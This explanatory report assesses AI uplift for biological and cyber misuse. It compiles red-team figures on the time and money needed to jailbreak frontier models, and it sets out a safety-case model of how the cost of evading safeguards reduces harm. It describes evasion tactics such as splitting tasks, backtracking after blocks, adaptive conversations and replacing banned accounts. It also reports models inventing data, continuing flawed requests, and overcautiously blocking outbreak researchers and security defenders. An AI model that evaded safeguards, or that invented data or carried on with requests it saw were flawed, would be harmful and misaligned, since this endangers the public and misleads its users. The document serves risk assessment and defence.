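Models gave no advantage on one of the longer tasks, in virology. Participants scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them, a difference too small to be meaningful. Everyone had received the published paper describing the key method, so the task mostly required reading it. Some refusals and a missing part of the instructions make the result harder to interpret, but a model can be expected to add little for people who already have the right source.

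Participants often did worse than a model working alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Copying the best model's answers would have nearly doubled the novices' score. The exception was a set of very difficult general questions, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. An AI model read the participants' written responses, and the figure is the share who gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker than saying that it was easy. The figure also matches 69 out of 77, although the study had only 57 participants, so some people may count more than once. The tasks were test questions about biology, many of which a developer might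 be happy to let its model answer. The result still suggests that ordinary safeguards in 2025 seldom hindered novices asking such questions, but it doesn't show how those safeguards would perform against a request for help with a weapon.

### Why the two trials disagree

The kind of task probably explains much of the gap between the trials. When the task is to produce text, a participant can hand in the model's text, so the measured uplift is close to the model's own ability minus whatever the participant loses in using the model. In a laboratory, the participant has to act on the text successfully.

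Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory. A wrong answer in Zhang's study lost the marks for one question, but a wrong choice of materials in the Active Site trial could ruin the weeks of competent work that followed.

Novices may also not know how to ask a model for the help they need. METR notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the Active Site participants, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts are relevant. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although a picture might have shown a problem that they couldn't describe.

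Within the group that had models, neither the amount of use nor the number of photographs predicted success in cell culture. This doesn't prove that practice is useless, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think that the models helped them less, while people in the internet group increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

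Ben's chances of getting through many steps depend on whether he notices wrong answers, and Zhang's results suggest he might often miss them. When participants with models said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet group. Most participants with models tried to verify the answers, yet those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Novices were evidently poor at judging when to overrule the model, and that weakness would matter less with a better model.

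### Written trials with 2026 models

A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million. METR counts four new frontier models released while participants were in the laboratory. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results from a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The existing trials with these models are written exercises, mostly from Anthropic and mostly with people who already have doctorates.

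In April 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a virus. Graders checked each protocol at 18 critical points, and a failure at any of them would have ruined the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
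| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet, so the model provided uplift on this task. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best one contained two critical failures. The people with Opus 4.5 could also spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, which may partly explain why the newer Opus 4.6 appears worse.

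Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. If failures were independent and every point equally hard, an average of 1.8 would mean that about 15% of protocols had no critical failures. At an average of 4.3, the share is below 1%. Under the same assumptions, the average would have to fall to about 0.7 before half of the protocols had none. A protocol can therefore improve a lot and still be almost certain to fail, after which a fairly small further improvement can change the outcome. Anthropic adds that even someone who had written a perfect protocol would be far from able to carry it out, because the work is difficult for experts.

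Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for a later model describes signs of stronger help. The company had released the model as Mythos 5 for vetted partners and as Fable 5, with more safeguards, for everyone else. In one exercise, six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better designs than all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

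Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. That may be right, but six teams are too few to show much. If training in the field made no difference, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. Even if specialists had a modest advantage, the result would not be very surprising. All six teams had the model, so the only baseline is the graders' estimate of how long the work would take without it.

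The exercises closer to weapons development gave mixed results. Five teams, each with a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled AI user, drew up plans for a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but graders found critical gaps in every plan. In a small chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. In both fields, reviewers complained of over-optimistic plans and invented data, and the model often carried on with a flawed request even after detecting the flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell whether the designs would work, because no one tested them in a laboratory.

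Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* nevertheless says that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, including capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. For people with training, the written trials support the claim of significant uplift. They provide much less support for the idea that Ben, who has no training, could use the model's help to make a working weapon.

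Outsiders have had little chance to check these judgments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment of the public evidence on a later Anthropic model, agrees that the model probably can't replace the rare experts who could design a new chemical or biological weapon. But it adds that this conclusion may depend on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, with only three judging chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of this risk.

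METR proposes keeping up by running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmark tests that developers rely on between trials. This suits a company that has already built safeguards it can tighten if the results are worrying, but not an open-weight release, which the developer can't take back.

### Whether help to experts matters more

Most of the laboratory evidence concerns novices, who are arguably the wrong people to study, since an expert may lack only one piece of a project and can also get more out of a model. Anthropic found in June that users with more scientific expertise could get more capability from Mythos 5. In an early GPT-4 trial published in 2024, OpenAI found that access to the model raised the accuracy of written plans by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists with doctorates and 0.25 points for students, although neither gain was statistically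 significant.

Novices, however, far outnumber experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices and 10 experts want to carry out an attack, and that each novice has a one in 100,000 chance of success and each expert a one in 100 chance. A model that triples the novices' chances adds 0.02 expected attacks, while one that raises the experts' chances by half adds 0.05. With 10,000 novices, tripling their chances adds 0.2, which is more than the increase from experts. Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't tell from the trials which group deserves more attention.

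The two groups also overlap. Three of the six biologists in Anthropic's design exercise were working outside their specialty and seem to have gained a lot. In the April tests, several experts independently observed that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, since people are worst at spotting errors in fields they don't know. If the observation is right, a competent scientist who needs help with the parts of a project outside his training may have more to gain than either Ben or a weapons specialist. Such a scientist has the hands-on skill that the Active Site participants lacked and can catch some of the model's mistakes.

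That would make Target B harder to reach, because such a person needs only a narrow jailbreak and asks many of the same questions as honest colleagues, so a monitor has less to detect. The low completion rate among novices in 2025 gives little reassurance about this group.

Laboratory trials with experts could measure the risk, but METR expects them to be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and work closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ widely in ability, so it is hard to say how well they would have done without a model. A commenter on *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the Active Site trial, replied that randomly assigning about 100 experts would probably solve this last problem. Random assignment would remove the bias, but with 50 people in each group and half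 of them succeeding without a model, the trial would have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raised success to about 76%. It would probably miss a rise from 50% to 60%.

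## Red-team measurements of what it costs to get past safeguards

Novices in the largest laboratory trial used models whose safety classifiers were off. Ben would have to get past those classifiers, so Target B depends on how much time or money that takes. Red teams have measured this in hours, attempts and dollars. Their results for leading models range from success in ten minutes to no success in 1,700 hours, largely because they used different attackers and definitions of success.

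### One answer or a finished task

In Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the effort needed to get past them depended on what counted as success. One outside partner sent the model single harmful requests, either plain or inside one of 30 public jailbreaks, and the model helped with none of them. Specialists at Britain's AISI took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack with software tools. When the model launched, they still could not reliably get it to finish long tasks.

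Getting past this one set of safeguards therefore took a few hours for an answer and a few days for part of a job. The time needed for a whole job is unknown. Ann needs only the answer, while Ben needs something closer to the whole job, although in biology he would ask questions rather than hand over tasks.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. To settle this under Target B, the two sides would have to establish how much the method unlocks and how reliably.

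When a model fails a task, a red team must also rule out that it simply lacked the ability. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked.

Most published figures are estimates of F, the one-off cost of finding a method. They leave out most of what account bans would add to c, the cost of each request.

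### Hours of expert time

AISI's researchers pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. They found one in every system they tested, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AISI published in December 2025. The jailbroken models reliably gave forbidden answers, and these were about as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax was small. The table adds figures from Davies, who leads this work, and from AISI's 2026 tests.

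| Model | Kind of request | Time AISI needed | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new method |
| Unnamed | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
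| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including multi-step tasks |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Cyberattacks | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then some multi-step work |

The first two rows are the source of a widely repeated claim that safeguards became 40 times harder to beat in six months. Each row describes a single search, and luck affects how long a search takes. If every minute of searching had the same chance of finding a jailbreak, the search times for two equally strong systems would still differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20. The first system fell to a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new method, which is better evidence of real progress.

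AISI doesn't name the two models, so the comparison doesn't show that any one company improved this much. Experts developed the attacks, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one.

Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric", but the 30-fold gap between biology and other requests on the same model is too large to ignore. He attributes it to developers' efforts to guard against a few kinds of request, and he thinks it explains why public evidence about jailbreaks is so confusing. A company can truthfully report strong safeguards against biological misuse, and people can post toxic output from the same model within days. Protection is uneven even within a category, since AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

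The 2026 results are harder to compare. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified. AISI had only a short time to test Fable 5 and was still adapting its methods to long tasks. It warned against treating the time it took as a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness or comparing that time directly with AISI's results for other models. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a later version, but severity is a judgment about what a jailbreak would enable, not how long one takes to find.

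### Bug bounties and hired testers

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find and report jailbreaks. Bounties attract many more people than a government team can employ, but most of them are less skilled and have fewer tools.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that by January 2026, red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they had found narrower ones.

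Anthropic then ran a bounty on Fable 5's cyber safeguards with Gray Swan, a company that organises such contests. The public part used Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak. Two methods each worked on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

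The public contest produced no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. If every hour had the same chance of producing one, this implies with 95% confidence that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. That estimate applies only under the contest's conditions. Participants spent about 36 seconds on each attempt, could not automate their attacks through the model's programming interface, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A serious attacker could probably automate attacks and return to earlier points, so the estimate could be much too high for such a person.

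AISI's faster progress is consistent with the bounty's results, because the bounty required a universal jailbreak that got cyber tasks completed, and AISI had not achieved that reliably either.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. It could split a task into harmless-looking pieces, take up to 400 turns, and backtrack whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Among the companies Anthropic hired, 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware written and failed. Trajectory Labs got a model with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but its method was not a universal jailbreak.

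In February 2026, AISI published an automated attack on closed models. The attack implies that attackers can replace some hours of expert work with computing and fees, but Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying it to Fable's safeguards and did not find a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is an unusually concrete but modest version of Target B. Ben has months but isn't a top expert, and none of these tests measured how long someone like him would take.

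### Cost in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates costs in dollars to compare companies under the same conditions. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers collected 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The researchers ran each attack on a few harmful requests in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber) and kept those that worked at least half the time. They then tested the remaining attacks on larger sets, ending with 72 requests per domain, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of these.

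| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost therefore varied more than a hundredfold, as FAR.AI emphasises in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These figures cover what an attacker pays to query the models. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and don't include the time needed to build them.

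The estimated cost also depends heavily on how it is calculated. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, dividing total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found gives $24 per jailbreak. An attacker who needs just one and wants to confirm that it is reliable would spend about $206, because many of the successes are variations on the same idea and confirming one takes about 100 requests. An attacker who skips the quick first screening and tests every candidate fully would spend $954. The models rank in the same order under each method, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the dollar amounts.

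Expertise considerably reduces the effort needed to get past safeguards. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, so someone with that experience would hardly need to search for a universal attack.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit for random search with these particular components, so a skilled attacker might be able to spend less. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in tests around the end of June, although AISI had found one for cyberattacks in six hours that April. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, which may explain the difference. But FAR.AI also left out all attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which its researchers acknowledge can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards.

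Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, so the hundredfold spread comes entirely from the other domains. But FAR.AI probably missed some universal jailbreaks, and was most likely to miss them in biology, where people who checked a sample of answers found that the automatic graders had missed a third of the real successes. If the graders missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The graders can't have missed that many for every attack, since ten of the expert's attacks passed the biology test on the older Grok 4.3.

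FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Answers obtained with a cheap jailbreak for Grok could therefore contain many errors, although accuracy tests on newer Claude models are a reason not to rely on that.

### What Cisco's 88% measures

In July 2026, news reports gave a much more alarming figure. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The headline added that attack success rates "hit 88%".

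That number appears to come from a different Cisco study, published in May. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker adapts to each reply. The highest success rate in the longer conversations was 88.3%, for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode turned off. That rate covers all the kinds of content tested, including hate speech and profanity, so it isn't a success rate for bioweapons questions. It also doesn't apply to any of the three chatbots in the July story.

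| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters that a finished product may have. They also chose difficult prompts, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users succeed. They typically made only five attacks per model on a given subject, too few to judge how well any one model protects that subject.

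The study shows that single-prompt tests understate what a persistent person can get from a model. OpenAI seems to agree. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company had already replaced its StrongREJECT-based jailbreak test with one that uses adaptive conversations.

Cisco measured how often an average attack gets something forbidden, while FAR.AI looked for a method that works on nearly every forbidden request in a domain. A model can do badly on the first test and well on the second. At a success rate of 11%, Ann would need about nine attacks on average to get something for her screenshot from Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest single-prompt rate in Cisco's study. That would take her an evening at most, but we can infer very little from the success rate about what Ben would have to spend.

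### Does robustness come from ability or investment?

AISI tested whether smarter models are harder to jailbreak by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. More capable models did slightly better, but capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). According to Davies, some people had expected jailbreaks to fade away once models became smart enough to understand what an attacker was doing. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who may be able to communicate with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

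Comparisons between versions of the same model support AISI's view that developers' investment matters more than a model's general ability. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal biology jailbreaks among FAR.AI's expert attacks fell from ten to none, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. A general increase in ability should have helped in all five, so targeted work on biology is a more likely explanation. In Cisco's tests, twice as many conversational attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 as against its smaller and less capable versions, Mini and Nano.

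Reasoning is a partial exception. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attack success rate in conversation from 88.3% to 43.5%, perhaps because the model had more opportunity to detect the attacker's goal. But FAR.AI still found dozens of universal jailbreaks when it tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings.

OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 AI chip, or about 80 years of continuous use. FAR.AI credits the results of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. It points out that other companies could copy methods their rivals have described publicly.

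This is encouraging for Target B, because developers can choose to invest, whereas they would have to wait for the ability to solve the problem. But protection then depends on every leading developer making that choice. An attacker who can't get help from Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, and if both models can do the job, getting past safeguards costs the attacker $58 rather than $14,000.

### Honest users who get blocked

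The easiest way to make a model harder to jailbreak is to have it refuse more, and the attack success rates from FAR.AI and Cisco don't penalise this.

CNAS argues that developers often have to block harmless requests to withstand the latest attacks, and cites Fable 5 as an example. SecurityBrief UK reported that Fable 5 has a wider safety margin than earlier models. That margin can catch harmless work that can resemble an attack, such as debugging, security fixes and malware analysis.

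Refusal rates can miss cases where safeguards worsen the answers to harmless requests. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects through the programming interface and 0.49% in the company's chat app. However, when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead, and this weaker answer doesn't count as a refusal.

The answer to a flagged request can be much weaker. In a test of writing working attacks for known Firefox flaws, the new model without these safeguards succeeded 88.4% of the time, and Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.8% of the time. Defenders sometimes write such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is, and they lose most of the new model's added benefit if the classifiers flag their work.

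Biologists face the same problem. Constantin's article, which retells a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. It also reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from Claude in five turns. The same filter could produce both results if the government scientists asked their questions directly and Cisco's researchers disguised theirs.

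Vetting users can reduce this burden. Anthropic gives selected partners Mythos 5 and directs other security professionals to a verification programme for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cyber and biology capabilities for defenders it trusts. Verification lets a company keep strict safeguards for everyone else, but it takes time, and a researcher facing an outbreak may not have applied in advance. It also gives attackers a reason to steal or fake a verified account.

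### When attackers share a method and developers patch it

AISI's ten-minute result shows how little time evasion takes once a jailbreak is published. If one person spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the search time averages 25 seconds per user.

A company that runs its own model can respond to a jailbreak by blocking it. FAR.AI's researchers therefore expect exact copies of popular jailbreaks to work less well, but they found that the underlying ideas often still worked once adapted. They estimate that the components of some successful attacks would take about fifteen minutes to find with a web search. After a patch, an attacker may therefore need only to adapt an old idea rather than discover a new one.

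Adapting a jailbreak to updated safeguards can still take a lot of work. Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox jailbreak against an earlier version of Fable's safeguards, then needed five days to make it succeed against the version Anthropic released. That is substantial effort for a method that unlocked one difficult task, although one case isn't enough to estimate how much work a typical patch adds.

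Frequent patches force an attacker to repeat the one-off effort F. Suppose Ben's project takes 150 days, the developer blocks each method he uses after 10 days, and each method takes seven hours to find. He would need 15 methods and 105 hours, and he would have to find them all without losing his account. If the developer took 75 days to block each method, he would need only two methods and 14 hours. How quickly a developer detects and fixes jailbreaks can therefore matter as much as how hard they are to find.

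Outsiders can't always tell whether a fix has worked. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI reported a universal jailbreak, but AISI could not verify the final version. Developers may also fix the reported examples without blocking the broader method of attack, so it helps to have the original red team try again.

Patches don't reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, attacks in conversation had success rates from 26% to 93%, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. Those rates understate the problem because users can remove the refusal training entirely.

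Davies expects the contest between attackers and defenders to continue for closed models. Whenever defenders have made progress over the past two years, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. A measured cost therefore applies to particular safeguards at a particular time, and developers need to repeat the measurement as attacks improve. Developers also depend on people reporting the attacks they find. Bounties encourage outsiders to report, but an attacker with a private method has good reason to keep it secret, so the developer has to detect it from how the attacker uses the model.

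## Models that turn evasion cost into misuse risk

How much harm safeguards prevent depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find, how often a misuser has to repeat that work, and how soon misusers give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a calculation that combines these factors. It uses the time a red team takes to find jailbreaks to estimate expected harm per year, which a developer can compare with the most harm it is prepared to risk.

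Three of the six authors, including Xander Davies, worked at AISI. They imagine a misuser who works alone, has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. They call the AI model "the assistant", which distinguishes it from the mathematical model.

### How the calculation works

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| t | Time spent on the project | |
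| T | Time a misuser will spend before giving up | Experts on the threat |
| f_T(t) | Probability density of T, which shows how common each value is | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t if nobody has deployed the assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the assistant's abilities |
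| p_post(t) | The same chance with a guarded assistant | Calculation |
| a | Expected number of attempts, here per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| r | Number of requests the assistant has answered so far | |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of the assistant's abilities |
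| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red team |

Expected harm per year, R, is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

with the integral running from zero to infinity. For each length of time that misusers might spend, the formula multiplies the chance of success by the share of misusers who stop at that point. Adding up the results gives the average chance of success per attempt. Multiplying by a and D turns this into damage per year.

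Using p_none in the formula gives R_none, the risk without the assistant, and using p_post gives R_post, the risk with a guarded one. The uplift is the difference:

U = R_post − R_none

Clymer and colleagues write p_pre in their formula for R_none, but by their definitions it should be p_none. With p_pre, U would be negative whenever safeguards slowed anyone down.

The remaining step is to get p_post from the red team's results:

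p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The term r/Q is the time it takes to reach request r without safeguards. Safeguards add E(r) to that time and change nothing else. Suppose an unguarded assistant would give Ben a 5% chance of success after 50 days and 150 requests. If evading safeguards for those 150 requests takes another 37.5 days, he reaches the same 5% chance after 87.5 days.

To measure E(r), the developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent the project, and red-teamers try to get the assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer), so an answer garbled by a jailbreak scores low. For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests answered against hours spent, then combines and extends the curves.

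Clymer and colleagues deliberately make the red-teaming exercise easier than real misuse. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, buy jailbreaks on the black market, and see a score after each submission. Ben, the hypothetical misuser, has to ask questions in the order his project raises them, and he may learn that an answer was wrong only when an experiment fails. The red-teamers also need a reason to try hard, so the developer pays bonuses for success and doesn't hire people who own shares in the company.

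Real bans would keep interrupting the red team's work, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team sets the size of that penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks.

### A worked example

Suppose Ben's project takes 100 eight-hour days and 300 requests with an unguarded assistant, so Q is three requests a day. It would take 240 days without an assistant. Suppose also that he can succeed only after he finishes, and that his chance of success is then fixed. This makes the risk proportional to the number of people who finish.

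People differ in how long they will keep going. Suppose this time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, an invented figure. The share willing to work for at least t days is then e^(−t/60).

| Situation | Days needed | Finishers per 1,000 people who start | Finishers added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 240 | 18 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 189 | 171 |
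| Safeguards with a one-off cost of 10 hours | 101.25 | 185 | 167 |
| Safeguards with a cost of 2 hours per request | 175 | 54 | 36 |

One-off evasion adds a day and a quarter and reduces the number of finishers by about 2%. Evasion on every request adds 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour days, and reduces the number by about 71%. Uplift, which excludes the 18 people who would have finished anyway, falls by about 79%.

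Critics of Anthropic's safeguards have made a similar point without the mathematics. They argue that if about ten hours of effort can jailbreak almost any model, safeguards at most slightly inconvenience anyone serious about building a biological weapon, because such a project takes much longer. The example supports their argument if the ten hours produce a universal jailbreak that keeps working.

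One reply is that finding a jailbreak means sending many suspicious requests, which gives the developer's monitors more chances to catch the attacker. This can make the search take much longer than it seems. If it leads to ten bans and each new account takes ten hours to arrange, the attacker spends a one-off 110 hours instead of ten, and the number of finishers falls by about a fifth, which is a real reduction but far less than 71%.

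The objection is also weaker if the ten hours of work produce only a narrow jailbreak. Suppose the assistant answers 280 of Ben's requests and blocks the other 20, and each blocked request needs its own ten-hour jailbreak. The jailbreaks then take 200 hours, or 25 days, and the number of finishers falls by about a third.

### Why costs have to recur

A developer can ban accounts so that users must repeatedly spend time replacing them. If Ben loses his account after every five requests on average and needs ten hours to replace it, bans add two hours per request, as in the table. If he can buy a new account in five minutes, bans add only one minute per request and achieve almost nothing.

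Patching can have the same effect. The hypothetical developer in the safety case updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that the classifiers caught, that people posted online or that bounty hunters submitted. Ben can use only about three answers a day, because he spends the rest of his time on other work. If a jailbreak takes six hours to find and lasts one day, he spends an average of two hours on jailbreaking per request.

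If the developer takes ten days to block each jailbreak, the same six hours cover 30 requests, or 12 minutes each, and the reduction in finishers falls from 71% to about 12%. Red-team reports usually give the hours needed to find a jailbreak, but this calculation also requires how many days it keeps working.

### Patience, luck and alternatives

Nobody has measured how long would-be attackers are willing to persist, and estimates of how much a delay reduces misuse depend on it. If persistence times follow an exponential distribution, the reduction depends on how the added delay compares with the average persistence time, regardless of how long the project would have taken without the delay. With an average of 30 days, a 75-day delay stops 92% of the attackers who would otherwise have finished, but with an average of 300 days it stops only 22%.

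An average can also hide a small group of very determined people. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 have a mean patience of 30 days and the other 100 have a mean of 330, so the overall mean is still 60. The 75-day delay now reduces the number of finishers by 42%, from 106 to 61, mostly by stopping people who were unlikely to finish anyway. Nearly all of the remaining 61 belong to the more patient group.

Luck has a similar effect. If half of the misusers happen to find a method that takes no time and the other half spend four hours per request, the average is still two hours, but the number who finish falls by only 46%. A developer who reports only the red team's average time would miss this, so Clymer and colleagues keep a separate curve for each red-teamer and treat E(r) as a random variable.

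These risk models also assume that misusers send a guarded assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unguarded one. Real misusers can switch to permitted questions or to another model. Suppose Ben could finish the project in 130 days with an open-weight model that has no safeguards. He will switch to it once evading the better assistant's safeguards would add more than 30 days to the project. When misusers can switch this way, safeguards that take two hours per request to evade reduce the number who finish by 39% instead of 71%, and raising the time to four hours makes no further difference.

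### Independent attempts, with time as the only cost

The calculation treats attempts as independent, but a leaked jailbreak makes everyone's project easier at once. Suppose that safeguards hold in nine years out of ten and fail completely in the tenth, with 54 finishers per 1,000 in an ordinary year and 189 in the bad one. The average is about 68. That average is correct if the red team's curves allow for leaks, but a government preparing for attacks would also want to know about the bad year. The formula also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although a successful attack could teach the next person how to do it and attract imitators.

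Clymer and colleagues also assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt needs. This can make safeguards look less effective than they are. Their imaginary developer reports the worst users to the police, but the assumption leaves out the threat of arrest because it doesn't add time to an attempt. At one ban for every five requests, Ben would be banned about 60 times. If each ban had a 2% chance of leading to a police report, the chance of at least one report would be 70%.

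The same assumption can also make the assistant look safer than it is. An assistant might help someone choose a more destructive plan, which raises D, or lead people to make attempts they otherwise wouldn't have made, which raises a. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected harm, however long each attempt takes.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and that the calculation is "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They recommend choosing cautious values but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Because so little is known about people's patience, a developer can't use the result to show that a product is safe to within a factor of two. The calculation is more reliable for comparing safeguards, because under most plausible assumptions an obstacle that people must overcome 300 times deters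 more of them than a similar obstacle they must overcome once.

### A month to respond

Safeguards that work at launch may fail later, when many more people are trying to get past them. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue for as long as the assistant is available. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

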